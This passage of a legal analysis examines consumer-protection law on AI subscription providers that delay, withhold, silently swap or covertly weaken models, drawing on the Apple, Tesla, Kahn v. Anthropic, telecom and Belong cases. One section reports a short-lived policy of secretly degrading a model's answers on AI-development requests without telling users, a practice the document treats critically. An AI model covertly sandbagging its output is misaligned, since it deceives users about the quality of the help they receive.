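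The EU and the UK ban certain bait practices outright, in Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and Schedule 20 of the DMCC Act, so a regulator need not show any effect on customers' decisions. A trader may not invite people to buy at a stated price if it has reasonable grounds to believe that it cannot supply reasonable quantities for a reasonable time, unless it discloses those grounds. A trader also may not invite people to buy one product and then refuse to take orders for it, or to deliver it within a reasonable time, in order to promote another. This second ban would cover a company that advertised Model B in a $20 plan, refused to provide it there and pushed customers towards a $200 plan. It would not cover a company that withheld Model B from everybody, unless the company was using Model B to sell something else.

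### Promises and forecasts

Most announcements of a coming model are probably sincere, so the bait rules seldom apply. Cases are harder when the company believed its own launch date. When someone makes a statement about the future, it can't be true or false in the way that "this plan includes Model A" can, so courts look at what the speaker knew or intended at the time.

Australia has a special rule. Under section 4 of the ACL, as published by the legal database AustLII, a representation about a future matter counts as misleading if the speaker lacked "reasonable grounds" for making it. The rule works in three steps:

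1. If the company produces no evidence of its grounds, the court must assume that it had none.
2. If it produces some evidence, that assumption falls away, but the court may still find the grounds inadequate.
3. The customer or regulator then has to prove the case in the usual way. The company never has to prove that its grounds were reasonable.

Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, calls the company's task an "evidential burden". For an AI company, useful evidence would include a release schedule, the test results available when it announced the model and a record of how long earlier models took to launch. An unqualified release date would be hard to justify if the company had not begun its safety tests. The company needs reasonable grounds at the time of the statement, so a later delay doesn't prove that it lacked them. In a 2025 appeal before the Federal Court of Australia, for example,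 a property buyer mainly argued that the developer had lacked reasonable grounds for representing that a building would have 11 floors.

American law has no equivalent presumption. Customers who sue over a broken promise usually have to show that, when the company made the promise, it did not intend to keep it or knew facts that made it unrealistic. That is difficult to show before they have seen the company's internal documents. The FTC has an easier task because it expects advertisers to have grounds for objective claims, which brings its position closer to Australia's.

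The EU and the UK have no special rule for forecasts. A court would ask what the average consumer understood about when the model would be available, and diligence is no defence if the claim was misleading. An honest but overconfident company may therefore face more legal risk there than in the United States. In any jurisdiction, it matters how specific the promise was. OpenAI's promise to release GPT-5.6 "in the coming weeks" left more room for delay than a promise that "all subscribers will have it on 1 October" would.

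### Apple's delayed Siri features

The closest precedent is Apple's delay of a smarter version of Siri, its voice assistant. Apple showed it in June 2024 and advertised it when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September, according to an account quoted in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026). In March 2025 Apple postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months.

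The first decision came from the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, which cannot impose fines. In April 2025 it found that the words "Available Now" on Apple's web page implied that all the features shown there, including the new Siri, had come with the phone. It considered Apple's footnotes not prominent enough to correct that impression and recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations.

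Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple over late Siri AI features in federal court in California on 19 March 2025 (some press reports say 2024), and the court later combined seven similar cases with his. The buyers sued under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law, among other laws. According to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026), they claimed that Apple had misled them into paying more for their phones. Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the buyers had not alleged that they relied on any misstatement.

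The two sides settled on 5 May 2026. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) confirms the reported figure of $250 million, which includes legal fees and administrative costs. Apple denied wrongdoing and pointed out that it had delivered more than 20 other AI features. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval on 17 July in its *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) but made no finding on whether Apple had broken the law. The final hearing is set for 29 September 2027.

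Buyers who file a claim should get about $25 per phone, and at most $95, from Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features. AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026) reports a claim deadline of 21 December 2026. The Next Web puts the number of eligible owners at roughly 36 million. Even before fees, the fund could pay $25 on only 10 million phones, so the $25 estimate depends on most owners not claiming. Some plaintiffs wanted separate groups for buyers with claims of different value. The judge refused, reasoning that the missing features were worth the same on every eligible phone.

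A settlement binds no other court, and the buyers had doubts about winning. Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* quotes their lawyers listing the timing of the features' eventual release among the risks of continuing the case. Still, $250 million is a large settlement for features that Apple said it expected to deliver. It covers phones bought from 10 June 2024, the day Apple first showed the features, to 29 March 2025, about three weeks after it announced the delay. An AI company can expect plaintiffs to propose similar dates, starting with the launch presentation rather than the first paid advertisement.

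AI subscribers would usually have lost less than these phone buyers. Tsai notes that returning an iPhone months later does little for someone who no longer has their old phone. A monthly subscriber can stop paying. Someone who paid for a year of a chatbot to get a promised model is in a position closer to the iPhone buyer's.

### Tesla's promises of full self-driving

Tesla's customers have had less success. Owners represented by Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy sued the company in California in September 2022. According to the firm's *CPM Pursuing California Class Action Against Tesla for Allegedly Misleading the Public*, Tesla advertised from 2016 that its new cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves, and presented the software as already working or close to ready. Tesla responded that it had merely failed to reach a "long-term aspirational goal", which was not fraud (Fortune,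 2023).

In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin let some Californian buyers of Tesla's Full Self-Driving package sue as a group. She excluded buyers of a cheaper package, Enhanced Autopilot, because its main functions did not depend on full self-driving, so Tesla's statements about self-driving would not have mattered to their decision (order summarised in Claims Journal, *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules*, 2025). An AI company could use the same reasoning against a customer who bought a basic plan that was never going to include the promised model.

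A federal appeals court undid Lin's order on 16 October 2026 because it found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The court did not decide whether Tesla misled anyone, but without a class action, few people will sue over the price of a software package, let alone a $20 subscription. Tesla buys no conventional advertising and reaches customers through its website, videos, events and Elon Musk's posts, according to Tushnet's (2025) summary of Lin's order. AI companies also announce models largely through blog posts and executives' social media accounts. Subscribers would have a better chance of suing together if the promise appeared on the checkout page, which they all had to pass through.

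The hardware claim is still the most dangerous one for Tesla, because it described the car as it was when sold. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy point out that Tesla admitted in 2026 that cars with older hardware need retrofitting for full self-driving. Owners filed another *Class Action Complaint* (2026) over the hardware claims in June. The equivalent claim for an AI company would be "Model B has passed our safety tests", which is true or false when made. Whether "Model B is coming this spring" is misleading depends on what the company expected when it said so.

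A court in Seoul read Tesla's promise more narrowly. On 29 October 2026 it rejected refund claims from 88 owners, finding that the package had never promised cars that needed no human involvement and that Tesla had already delivered some of its functions, as Colliander (2026) reported in *Domstol*. South Korea's legal system is not among the four compared here, but a company that had delivered most of a plan's other features would surely raise the same defence elsewhere.

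Regulators had more success than the owners did. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly. Tesla avoided a suspension of its licence to sell cars by changing its marketing, and did not have to make the cars drive themselves.

### A model promised in four weeks

Suppose that on 1 March a company announces, "Every subscriber will get Model B on 29 March." It puts the sentence on its sales page and sells annual plans for $240. On 17 March, a tester finds that Model B can help users break into the control systems of power stations. The company's safety board postpones the launch indefinitely on 19 March, but the company leaves the old date on its sales page until 21 March, when it posts a notice of the delay in its place and emails everyone who has subscribed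 since the announcement.

The announcement was lawful on 1 March if the company meant it and had good grounds. The grounds might be that Model B was finished, early tests had gone well and the last three models had each launched less than four weeks after reaching that stage. If the company knew it had not begun the tests that could stop the launch, the unconditional promise would be hard to defend in Australia. In the United States, the company's sincerity might be enough to defeat a private claim, though the FTC could still object.

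The sentence was lawful on 1 March but can still be unlawful three weeks later, because the sales page repeats it to every new visitor. English courts have long applied this idea to contracts. In With v. O'Flanagan (1936), a doctor selling a medical practice stated its income accurately but then fell ill, and most of the patients left before the buyer signed. The buyer could cancel the contract because the doctor had not mentioned the change.

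The company should therefore take down the date as soon as it has a serious reason to doubt it, which is probably 17 March. A court might allow a day or so to check that the tester was right. By 19 March the company knows the promise is false, and any further sales that rely on it are hard to excuse.

| Customer | What the company knew at the time | Claim for being misled | Claim for late or missing supply |
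|---|---|---|---|
| Joined last year and has not renewed since | Not relevant, as the promise did not affect the purchase | None | Unlikely |
| Bought an annual plan on 5 March | It expected to launch on time | Weak if it had good grounds | Possible, strongest in Australia |
| Bought on 18 March | It knew of the flaw but had not decided to delay | Arguable, especially in Australia | Possible |
| Bought on 20 March | It had decided to delay | Strong in all four legal systems | Possible |
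| Bought on 23 March | It had published the delay | None, if the notice was easy to see | None based on the old date |

The customer who bought on 5 March is the most difficult case, because the company may not have misled anyone that day. In Australia, section 36 could still make the company liable for failing to supply, by 29 March, everything the customer paid for. The company would have to argue either that Model B was not part of the paid service or that the cause of the delay was beyond its control. The second argument is awkward because the company itself stopped the launch. In the EU, a seller's public statements help determine what buyers may reasonably expect of a digital product, unless the seller corrected them before the sale. Here the correction came on 21 March, after the customer had bought. An American customer would need to show that the promise became part of the contract,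 and the terms may well allow the company to change its plans.

By 20 March the company had decided to delay the release, so it had the knowledge it lacked on 5 March. The sales page was false when the 20 March customer read it, and in Australia the company was also taking money for something it should have known it couldn't supply on time. The customer could plausibly claim under the CLRA that the company intended not to sell as advertised. The company could answer that the people running the sales page had not yet heard from the safety board, but that answer would not help it in the EU.

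Each customer's loss is the extra amount they paid because of the promise, which may be less than $240 since they can still use Model A. It could be most of the price for someone who would otherwise have stayed on the free plan, but may be nothing for someone who wanted an annual plan anyway. Before claiming damages under the CLRA, customers must give the company 30 days' notice and demand a remedy, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1782*. The company can use that time to offer refunds.

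The remedies in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1780* include damages, restitution, an order to stop the unlawful practice and "any other relief that the court deems proper". In theory, that last phrase could cover an order to release Model B. But a judge seems very unlikely to order the release of a model that helps people attack power stations when a refund would compensate the customers.

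## What the cases on advertised service levels decide

Apple and Tesla sold products by advertising features they had not yet delivered. In a larger group of cases, companies promised a particular amount or speed of service and supplied less. One of them, Kahn v. Anthropic, concerns an AI subscription and shows how a federal court in California interprets a page describing subscription plans. The others come from telecoms, where regulators have argued with phone companies for years about words such as "unlimited".

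### The "5x or 20x more usage" claim

When Karl Kahn sued in June 2026, Anthropic sold individuals three paid plans. Pro cost $17 to $20 a month, Max 5x cost $100 and Max 20x cost $200. All three included Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so they differed mainly in how much a subscriber could use. According to Kahn's *Class Action Complaint*, the plan page carried the line "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro". The payment screen repeated both multipliers and labelled the Max 20x plan "Save 50%".

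Anthropic limited usage per five-hour session and per week. The multipliers were accurate for a session, so a Max 20x subscriber could do 20 times as much in one as a Pro subscriber, but the weekly limit was far less than 20 times higher. Kahn, who had moved from Pro to Max 5x in January 2026 and to Max 20x in April, alleged that one fully used session could consume 15% of the weekly allowance. At that rate, seven of the 33 full sessions that fit in a week would exceed the allowance.

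The weekly figures came from emails Anthropic sent subscribers around 28 July 2025 to announce the weekly limits. Each plan had a separate email estimating how many hours "most" users could expect. Kahn's lawyers compared the three emails' estimates for Sonnet 4, one of the models in Claude Code.

| Plan | Weekly hours in Anthropic's email | Weekly hours if the multiplier applied | Actual multiple of Pro |
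|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40–80 | 40–80 | 1 |
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 200–400 | 3.5 |
| Max 20x | 240–480 | 800–1,600 | 6 |

The multiples are the same at both ends of the ranges, since 140 is 3.5 times 40 and 280 is 3.5 times 80. Some figures exceed the 168 hours in a week because a subscriber can run several copies of Claude Code at once. For Opus 4, a stronger model, the emails listed 15 to 35 hours on Max 5x and 24 to 40 on Max 20x, so Max 20x subscribers paid twice as much for only 1.1 to 1.6 times the hours.

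These numbers make the "Save 50%" label look worse. At the low end of each range, and with Pro priced at $20, a subscriber paid 50 cents a month for each weekly hour of Sonnet 4 on Pro, 71 cents on Max 5x and 83 cents on Max 20x. Subscribers couldn't have worked this out from the emails alone, because each received only the email for their own plan.

The emails are good evidence of what Anthropic knew about its limits in July 2025, but weaker evidence of what Kahn received, because they gave rough estimates for the models of that time and Kahn bought Max 20x nine months later.

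### What the judge decided

On 6 November 2026 Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ruled on Anthropic's motion to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Tse did not find that Anthropic had misled anyone. He also applied a test from Whiteside v. Kimberly Clark (2024) that favours plaintiffs. It allows a judge to dismiss a claim of misleading advertising only if the advertisement itself makes it impossible to prove that reasonable consumers were likely to be deceived.

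Anthropic's main defence was that its terms clearly described the multipliers as usage per session, and that a customer could reach another reading only by "impermissible leaps", according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026), a litigation news report. It also pointed out that its website disclosed both session and weekly limits. In a filing covered in Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*, the company denied having promised any fixed rate.

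The phrase "20x more usage than Pro" does not specify a period. Anthropic interpreted it as usage per session because its system measures usage by session. Tse relied on the billing period instead. "Because payments are due monthly", he wrote in Justia's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, reasonable consumers would plausibly expect 5 or 20 times more usage per month. He also quoted a Max 20x subscriber who had used half the weekly allowance by the third day. A week earlier, the same person had worked just as heavily on the cheaper Max 5x plan, and the allowance had lasted until Saturday.

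Anthropic's disclosure did not change the result. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026), the sales page had an asterisk after "more usage", but the attached note mentioned only that limits applied. To learn that the multipliers applied per session, a buyer had to follow the note's link to a page of tips on usage limits, then another link to an article on the Max plan. Buyers could subscribe without opening either page. Tse called the explanation "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages".

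The short note gave buyers no reason to doubt the monthly reading, so they had no reason to click, whether the explanation was one hyperlink away or two. In McGinity, Procter & Gamble could rely on a back label to clarify the ambiguous shampoo name "Nature Fusion". Anthropic might have hoped for the same treatment, but a shopper can turn a bottle over in a second, and "20x" is much more definite than "Nature Fusion".

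Anthropic also argued that a Claude subscription is neither a "good" nor a "service" under the CLRA. The statute defines goods as tangible items, and in Ferrington v. McAfee (2010) another judge in the same district held that antivirus software was neither a good nor a service. Tse rejected the argument for Claude Max. For withheld models, this may matter more than anything he wrote about usage, because if Anthropic had won, no subscriber could have used the CLRA to complain about Claude, whether over usage limits or a missing model. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, but they may well agree with it. A chatbot subscriber pays for work that the provider's computers do each time the chatbot is used, which looks more like a service than a downloaded program does.

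### Which claims survived

Kahn and a second subscriber, Solomon Smith, brought six claims. Smith's CLRA claim survived, as did the claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, but Tse dismissed Kahn's CLRA claim because Kahn had not given enough detail to show personal rather than commercial use (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). Many people who pay $200 a month for a coding tool will have the same difficulty showing personal use.

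Tse also dismissed the claims under the UCL and the FAL, probably because of Sonner v. Premier Nutrition (2020). In that case, the federal appeals court that covers California held that plaintiffs in federal court cannot get restitution under the UCL if ordinary damages would compensate them. Tse can't have found the advertising acceptable, since Smith's CLRA claim passed the reasonable consumer test, which governs all three California statutes. California's own courts don't apply the Sonner limit, so a subscriber who sued there could still rely on the UCL and the FAL.

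AI companies may be more worried by the contract claim's survival than by the rulings on advertising. It means a line on a sales page could be part of what the company agreed to supply, even if the terms of service don't repeat it. A subscriber could try the same argument with a line about "priority access" to new models.

Finally, Kahn and Smith complained that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during billing periods that customers had already paid for. Tse rejected this claim, which is the part of the case most like withdrawing a model halfway through a paid month. The reason for the rejection therefore matters, but Constantin reports only the result.

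By elimination, this was probably the claim for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that American courts read into every contract. The California Supreme Court held in Carma Developers v. Marathon (1992) that the covenant cannot forbid what the contract expressly permits. If Tse relied on Anthropic's warning that it may change plans at its discretion, a provider with a similar clause would have a good defense against a subscriber who invoked the covenant over a withdrawn model, at least if the clause was valid. But if Kahn and Smith lost because they were vague about which limits changed and when, the ruling does little to protect providers.

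The two contract rulings are compatible on either view, because a right to change a plan later does not allow a company to supply at the outset less than the page describes.

Tse let the plaintiffs amend the claims he had dismissed, including the one about changes during a billing period. Radar Digital gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for amending, and 16 December as the deadline for Anthropic to respond if the plaintiffs do not amend. If the case continues, the plaintiffs will have to persuade the court to let them sue on behalf of all Max subscribers. They are better placed than Tesla's customers were, because the multipliers appeared on the screens buyers went through before paying.

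Anthropic had already changed the plans about a week before the ruling. Radar Digital reports that Ultra replaced Max 20x at the same $200 price, with ten times Pro's weekly usage advertised and no five-hour limit for verified accounts. The $100 plan, now called Max, offers five times Pro's usage per session and per week. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic now states the period each usage multiple covers, which the old wording left out.

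### "Unlimited" data and advertised broadband speeds

AT&T stopped selling unlimited data plans to new smartphone customers in 2010 but let existing customers keep theirs. From 2011 it slowed those customers' connections once they had used a set amount of data in a month, in some cases as little as two gigabytes. The FTC sued in 2014, alleging that AT&T had done this to at least 3.5 million customers, more than 25 million times in all, and had cut their speeds by 80 to 90%. AT&T presented the policy as a way to manage congestion, but according to the FTC, AT&T slowed heavy users whether or not the network was busy.

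AT&T answered that it had told customers through a press release, notices on their bills and text messages. That is much more notice than Anthropic gave with its two hyperlinks. No court decided whether it was enough, because the parties spent years disputing whether the FTC had authority over a phone company and then settled in November 2019. AT&T paid $60 million, or about $17 for each customer the FTC had counted. It could keep slowing connections but could no longer advertise the speed or amount of its data without prominently disclosing any important restrictions. The FTC explained that fine print and hyperlinks would not meet this requirement.

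The FTC had also accused AT&T of acting unfairly by slowing service for customers who were partway through fixed-term contracts and would have owed a fee for leaving. This resembles the complaint in Kahn about mid-period changes, although a Claude subscriber on a monthly plan can leave far more cheaply. The settlement left the unfairness claim undecided.

Australia's Federal Court went further in 2010, when it found that Optus had misled customers about its "Think Bigger" and "Supersonic" broadband plans. Optus advertised a large total data allowance, split between peak and off-peak hours. Once customers used up the peak data, Optus slowed their whole connection to 64 kilobits per second, which made any remaining off-peak data nearly useless. The court fined Optus A$5.26 million, which an appeal court reduced to A$3.61 million. Claude Max had the same structure, with a second limit that kept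 customers from getting the full benefit of the advertised amount.

In late 2017 Telstra, Optus and TPG admitted that they had sold broadband plans with maximum speeds that some customers' lines could not reach. They gave the ACCC court-enforceable undertakings to let affected customers get a refund, move to a cheaper plan or leave without paying a fee. The undertakings covered about 42,000 Telstra customers, 8,700 Optus customers and 8,000 TPG customers.

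In the second round of speed cases, the three companies had promised buyers of faster plans that they would check the speed of each line after connection, tell the customer if it fell short and offer a remedy, but they often did not. The ACCC sued in 2021, the companies admitted the breaches, and in November 2022 the Federal Court ordered penalties of A$15 million for Telstra, A$13.5 million for Optus and A$5 million for TPG. The breaches affected about 120,000 customers. The court penalised the companies for failing to check speeds and inform customers, not for having slow lines. An AI company that promises to email subscribers before it removes a model should likewise expect a regulator to hold it to that promise, even if it was free to remove the model.

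| Dispute | What the company promised | What customers got | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC v. AT&T Mobility | "Unlimited" data | Speeds cut by 80–90% after a set amount, the FTC alleged | US$60 million settlement in 2019 |
| ACCC v Optus | A large monthly allowance | A near-unusable connection once the peak part ran out | Penalty of A$3.61 million after appeal |
| ACCC and Telstra, Optus, TPG (2017) | Maximum speeds for each plan | Lines that could not reach them | Remedies for about 59,000 customers |
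| ACCC v Telstra, Optus, TPG (2022) | A speed check, a warning and a remedy | Often none of these | Penalties of A$33.5 million in total |
| Kahn v. Anthropic | "5x or 20x more usage than Pro" | 3.5 or 6 times per week, the plaintiffs alleged | Some claims survived a motion to dismiss in 2026 |

The EU wrote a similar principle into telecoms law. Under its 2015 Open Internet Regulation, a significant and continuous or recurring gap between the contracted and measured speeds counts as non-conformity, which entitles the customer to remedies under national law. British providers that have signed the regulator Ofcom's code on broadband speeds have 30 days to bring a slow line up to its guaranteed minimum speed. If they cannot, they must let the customer leave without penalty.

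### When a promise is definite enough

Under the rule common to these cases, a company must keep a measurable promise as its customers would naturally understand it, and a qualification they have to search for rarely changes that understanding. Support for the rule is uneven. AT&T never admitted liability, and Kahn has not got past the pleadings. Only the Australian courts imposed penalties, and in 2022 they did so on admitted facts. I would still be surprised if a court in any of the four legal systems rejected the rule outright.

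In Consumer Advocates v. EchoStar (2003), a California appeal court held that a satellite television company's claims of "crystal clear" pictures and "CD quality" sound were puffery. But EchoStar had also promised 50 channels and an on-screen guide covering up to seven days, and the court allowed those claims to go to trial because the number of channels and days could be checked.

### From usage limits to access to a model

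A promise of access to a model is easier to test than a promised broadband speed, because a subscriber either has access or doesn't. Broadband speed varies with the time of day and the quality of the wiring, so both sides need measurements. A Max subscriber can check in a few seconds whether Claude Fable 5.2 is available. If the plan page lists Fable and the subscriber can't use it, the company has provided none of the promised access to that model.

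A company can face a lawsuit for removing an advertised function, not just for reducing a speed or allowance. Sony had advertised that PlayStation 3 owners could install another operating system on the console, then disabled the function with a software update in 2010, citing security. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network. A federal judge dismissed the owners' case, an appeals court revived part of it in 2014, and Sony eventually agreed to pay up to $3.75 million.

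Withholding a model also often reduces an advertised quantity. Suppose a plan offers "100 messages a week with Model B", and a toxicology student finds that a safety filter sends 40 of them to Model A. The company tells the student each time. (Silent replacement raises other questions, which come up in Pascual v. Anthropic and the ACCC's case over Telstra's Belong brand.) The student still gets only 60 of the 100 advertised messages with Model B. If the only warning about the filter was in a help article, the company is in much the same position as Anthropic was over its session limits.

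Quoting an average across all subscribers, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, might not help the company. The advertised number in Kahn was also accurate on one measure, but the judge thought customers could reasonably expect a different measure. The risk is greatest if the company advertises the plan to life scientists.

The rule helps much less with "our most advanced models". Tse used the context of "20x more usage", a monthly price, to work out what the phrase left unstated. The same approach supports reading "our most advanced models" as the models on sale, so Kahn's reasoning may favour the company over a subscriber who claims a right to an unreleased model.

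The difference between providing less usage and withholding a model matters most when the court has to put a figure on the customer's loss. A Max 20x buyer who expected 20 units of Pro usage for $200 and received 6 can argue that the 6 were worth $60, which makes the overpayment $140 a month. Anthropic could reply that six Pro subscriptions would have cost $120, so the loss was at most $80, and perhaps nothing for someone who never reached the weekly limit. The court can start from either calculation, but neither works for a customer who got Model A without Model B. Lawyers would have to commission a survey of what buyers would pay for the plan with and without Model B, and the difference might be very small if most subscribers can't tell the two models apart.

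### Whether the precedents reach safety decisions at all

A company's lawyers could argue that these cases don't apply to withholding a dangerous model. AT&T's customers had bought data and Kahn had bought usage, and each company allegedly kept back part of what it had sold, but nobody has bought an unreleased model. AT&T could also go on slowing its heaviest users after its case, and Tse did not tell Anthropic to abolish weekly limits. If the cases lead only to clearer web pages and refunds, a safety team can ignore them. And although a court can compare 6 with 20, it has no agreed unit for comparing two models when one may be better at mathematics and worse at writing.

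That argument is right about a model that the company has neither sold nor promised, but it is much weaker once a model has been on sale. Subscribers who chose a plan because it listed Model B have bought access to Model B, and a court could see that they have lost it without ranking the two models. The court would not need a new unit either, because it could count days. If the company withdraws Model B on the tenth day of a 30-day billing period, subscribers have had it for nine days, and the missing 21 are as easy to count as hours of Sonnet 4.

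The prospect of paying refunds could make an executive hesitate to withdraw a model on thin evidence of danger, even though no judge would order the company to restore it. A company with two million subscribers at $20 a month would pay $10 million if it had to return a quarter of one month's fee. It can avoid most of that cost by stating on the plan page, next to the model's name, that it may block or withdraw the model for safety reasons and what subscribers will get if it does.

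## Blocking or replacing a model without telling the customer

Customers can learn from a warning on the plan page that a company may sometimes block a model, but not which of their answers came from a weaker one. Suppose a subscriber selects Model B, the strongest model in the plan, and asks it to check a home router's software for security holes. A safety filter flags the request. The company can handle the request in four ways.

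| Design | What the company does | What the customer sees | What the customer believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Blocks the request | A message about the block | Correctly, that Model B won't answer |
| Announced switch | Sends the request to weaker Model A | An answer labelled "Model A" | Correctly, that Model A answered |
| Unannounced substitution | Sends the request to Model A | An ordinary answer | Wrongly, that Model B answered |
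| Unannounced performance cut | Weakens Model B for this request | An ordinary answer | Wrongly, that Model B can do no better |

Switching models and telling the customer carries the least legal risk, because the customer knows what happened and still gets an answer. Refusing openly is equally honest, but the customer gets no answer to that request, so a complaint about value for money is somewhat stronger.

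Replacing a model without telling the customer is much riskier. If the screen still shows Model B's name, the company has made a false statement about what it supplied. The FTC would presume the statement material, and the EU and British rules on misleading actions would cover it. If the screen shows no name, the company has to justify not disclosing the replacement.

An unannounced performance cut is probably the riskiest design. The company could argue that the label is accurate, since Model B did answer. But the company made the answer worse on purpose, and the customer may conclude that no better answer exists and leave a security hole in the router unfixed. Customers are also less likely to sue over a performance cut because it is harder to detect than a substitution, which can show up in a log, but that difficulty would not help the company defend a lawsuit.

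### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI gave general notice of its routing in advance but did not tell users each time it switched their model. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user is in acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected".

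Users discovered the routing on 27 September, according to one user's account, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message on "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that those topics went beyond the acute distress OpenAI had first described. Turley also said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, in the same statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on 28 September. Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) reported that many paying subscribers objected to what they saw as silent overrides of their choice.

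OpenAI could fairly argue that a reasoning model handles a crisis better, so nobody received an inferior service. That argument is good when the user is in danger, but weaker when a subscriber who chose GPT-4o for its manner writes about a sad film and gets a reply from another model. The offer to name the model on request helps only people who already suspect a switch.

OpenAI's Codex had a similar problem in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that filters sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI turned on the filters before the customer notices were ready. At first, only a test version of one Codex program displayed a notice, and OpenAI promised notices elsewhere within days. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user recounted finding the tool slower and "very different" on 12 February, turning on its logs and seeing GPT-5.2's name.

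### Safeguards on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it switched users to Claude Opus 4.8 on topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and cut Fable 5's performance on another topic without announcing it. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described only the switch and promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

The launch post did not mention the performance cut for requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of its 319-page system card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, preserved the original wording, in which Anthropic said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying light extra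 training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Someone who read only the launch post would have assumed that Fable 5 always told users when a safeguard applied. Anthropic's best defence is that it published the exception in the system card on launch day, and that the people affected, AI developers, do read system cards. They found the passage within hours. But a developer who knew the policy still could not tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

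Critics called the policy "secret sabotage", and Anthropic reversed it after a day. A spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that "we made the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June Anthropic amended the system card to describe a visible switch to an Opus model. The next day it took Fable 5 offline for unrelated reasons.

Few people could have sued over those two days. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, so a rival laboratory would have been a weak plaintiff. A student whose thesis project the filter flagged by mistake would have had a better case.

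Anthropic is much more open about its current safeguards. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the Claude apps show a notice at each switch and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Customers can turn switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. The checks also cover files, web results and other material that the customer didn't type, so without a notice a customer might never guess what had gone wrong.

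Anthropic bills for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, including those stopped by its biology filter. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A customer whose harmless question triggers the filter therefore pays for a refusal. Because Anthropic publishes the rule, a claim for misleading conduct would be difficult, but a customer could understandably complain about poor value.

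### Telstra's silent cut to upload speeds

The closest court decision concerns Belong, a low-cost internet brand owned by Telstra. In October and November 2020, Belong cut the maximum upload speed of 8,897 customers from 40 megabits per second to 20 without telling them. Their download speed stayed the same. The change saved Telstra A$7 per customer each month.

Belong had monitored 9,038 customers for 42 days to check whether they would miss the faster uploads, and concluded that about 98.5% of them never or rarely exceeded 20 megabits per second. When Belong's new head, Jana Kotatko, learned of the switch months later, she told colleagues that it didn't matter whether customers had felt the effect. Belong then informed some of them and reported itself to the ACCC.

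Justice Snaden reached a similar view in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Telstra Limited* (2025). Telstra admitted misleading the customers who had joined while Belong was still publishing the 40-megabit figure. It contested the claim for 6,112 others, who had joined after the figure disappeared from Belong's website and had simply bought a "Premium" plan. The judge ruled against Telstra on the following reasoning:

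1. Upload speed is an essential feature by which customers can tell one internet plan from another.
2. Customers would therefore reasonably expect to hear about a reduction, especially on a plan sold as "Premium" and one they were unlikely to detect themselves.
3. Belong said nothing and kept sending the usual bills.
4. Its silence therefore conveyed, falsely, that the service had not changed.

The monitoring was no defence, because the court was deciding whether the message was false, not whether customers noticed. The ACCC lost on one part of section 29 for the 6,112 customers, because a message that the service was the same as before did not describe a "particular" standard or quality, as that part requires. It still succeeded under section 18 and under the part of section 29 on performance characteristics.

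Belong's terms had promised customers reasonable notice before it moved them to another service. Justice Snaden did not rely on that promise, because few customers would have read it. An AI company therefore can't protect itself simply by leaving a promise of notice out of its terms. By the same reasoning, a disclosure that few customers read, such as a paragraph on page 13 of a system card, probably wouldn't do much to change what subscribers expect.

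In October 2025, in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Telstra Limited (No 2)* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia approved an A$18 million penalty that the two sides had proposed. The parties put this at about A$2,000 per customer. At A$7 a month per customer, Telstra would have needed 24 years to save that much. It also agreed to give customers A$15 for every month on the slower service, more than A$2.3 million in all, according to the ACCC.

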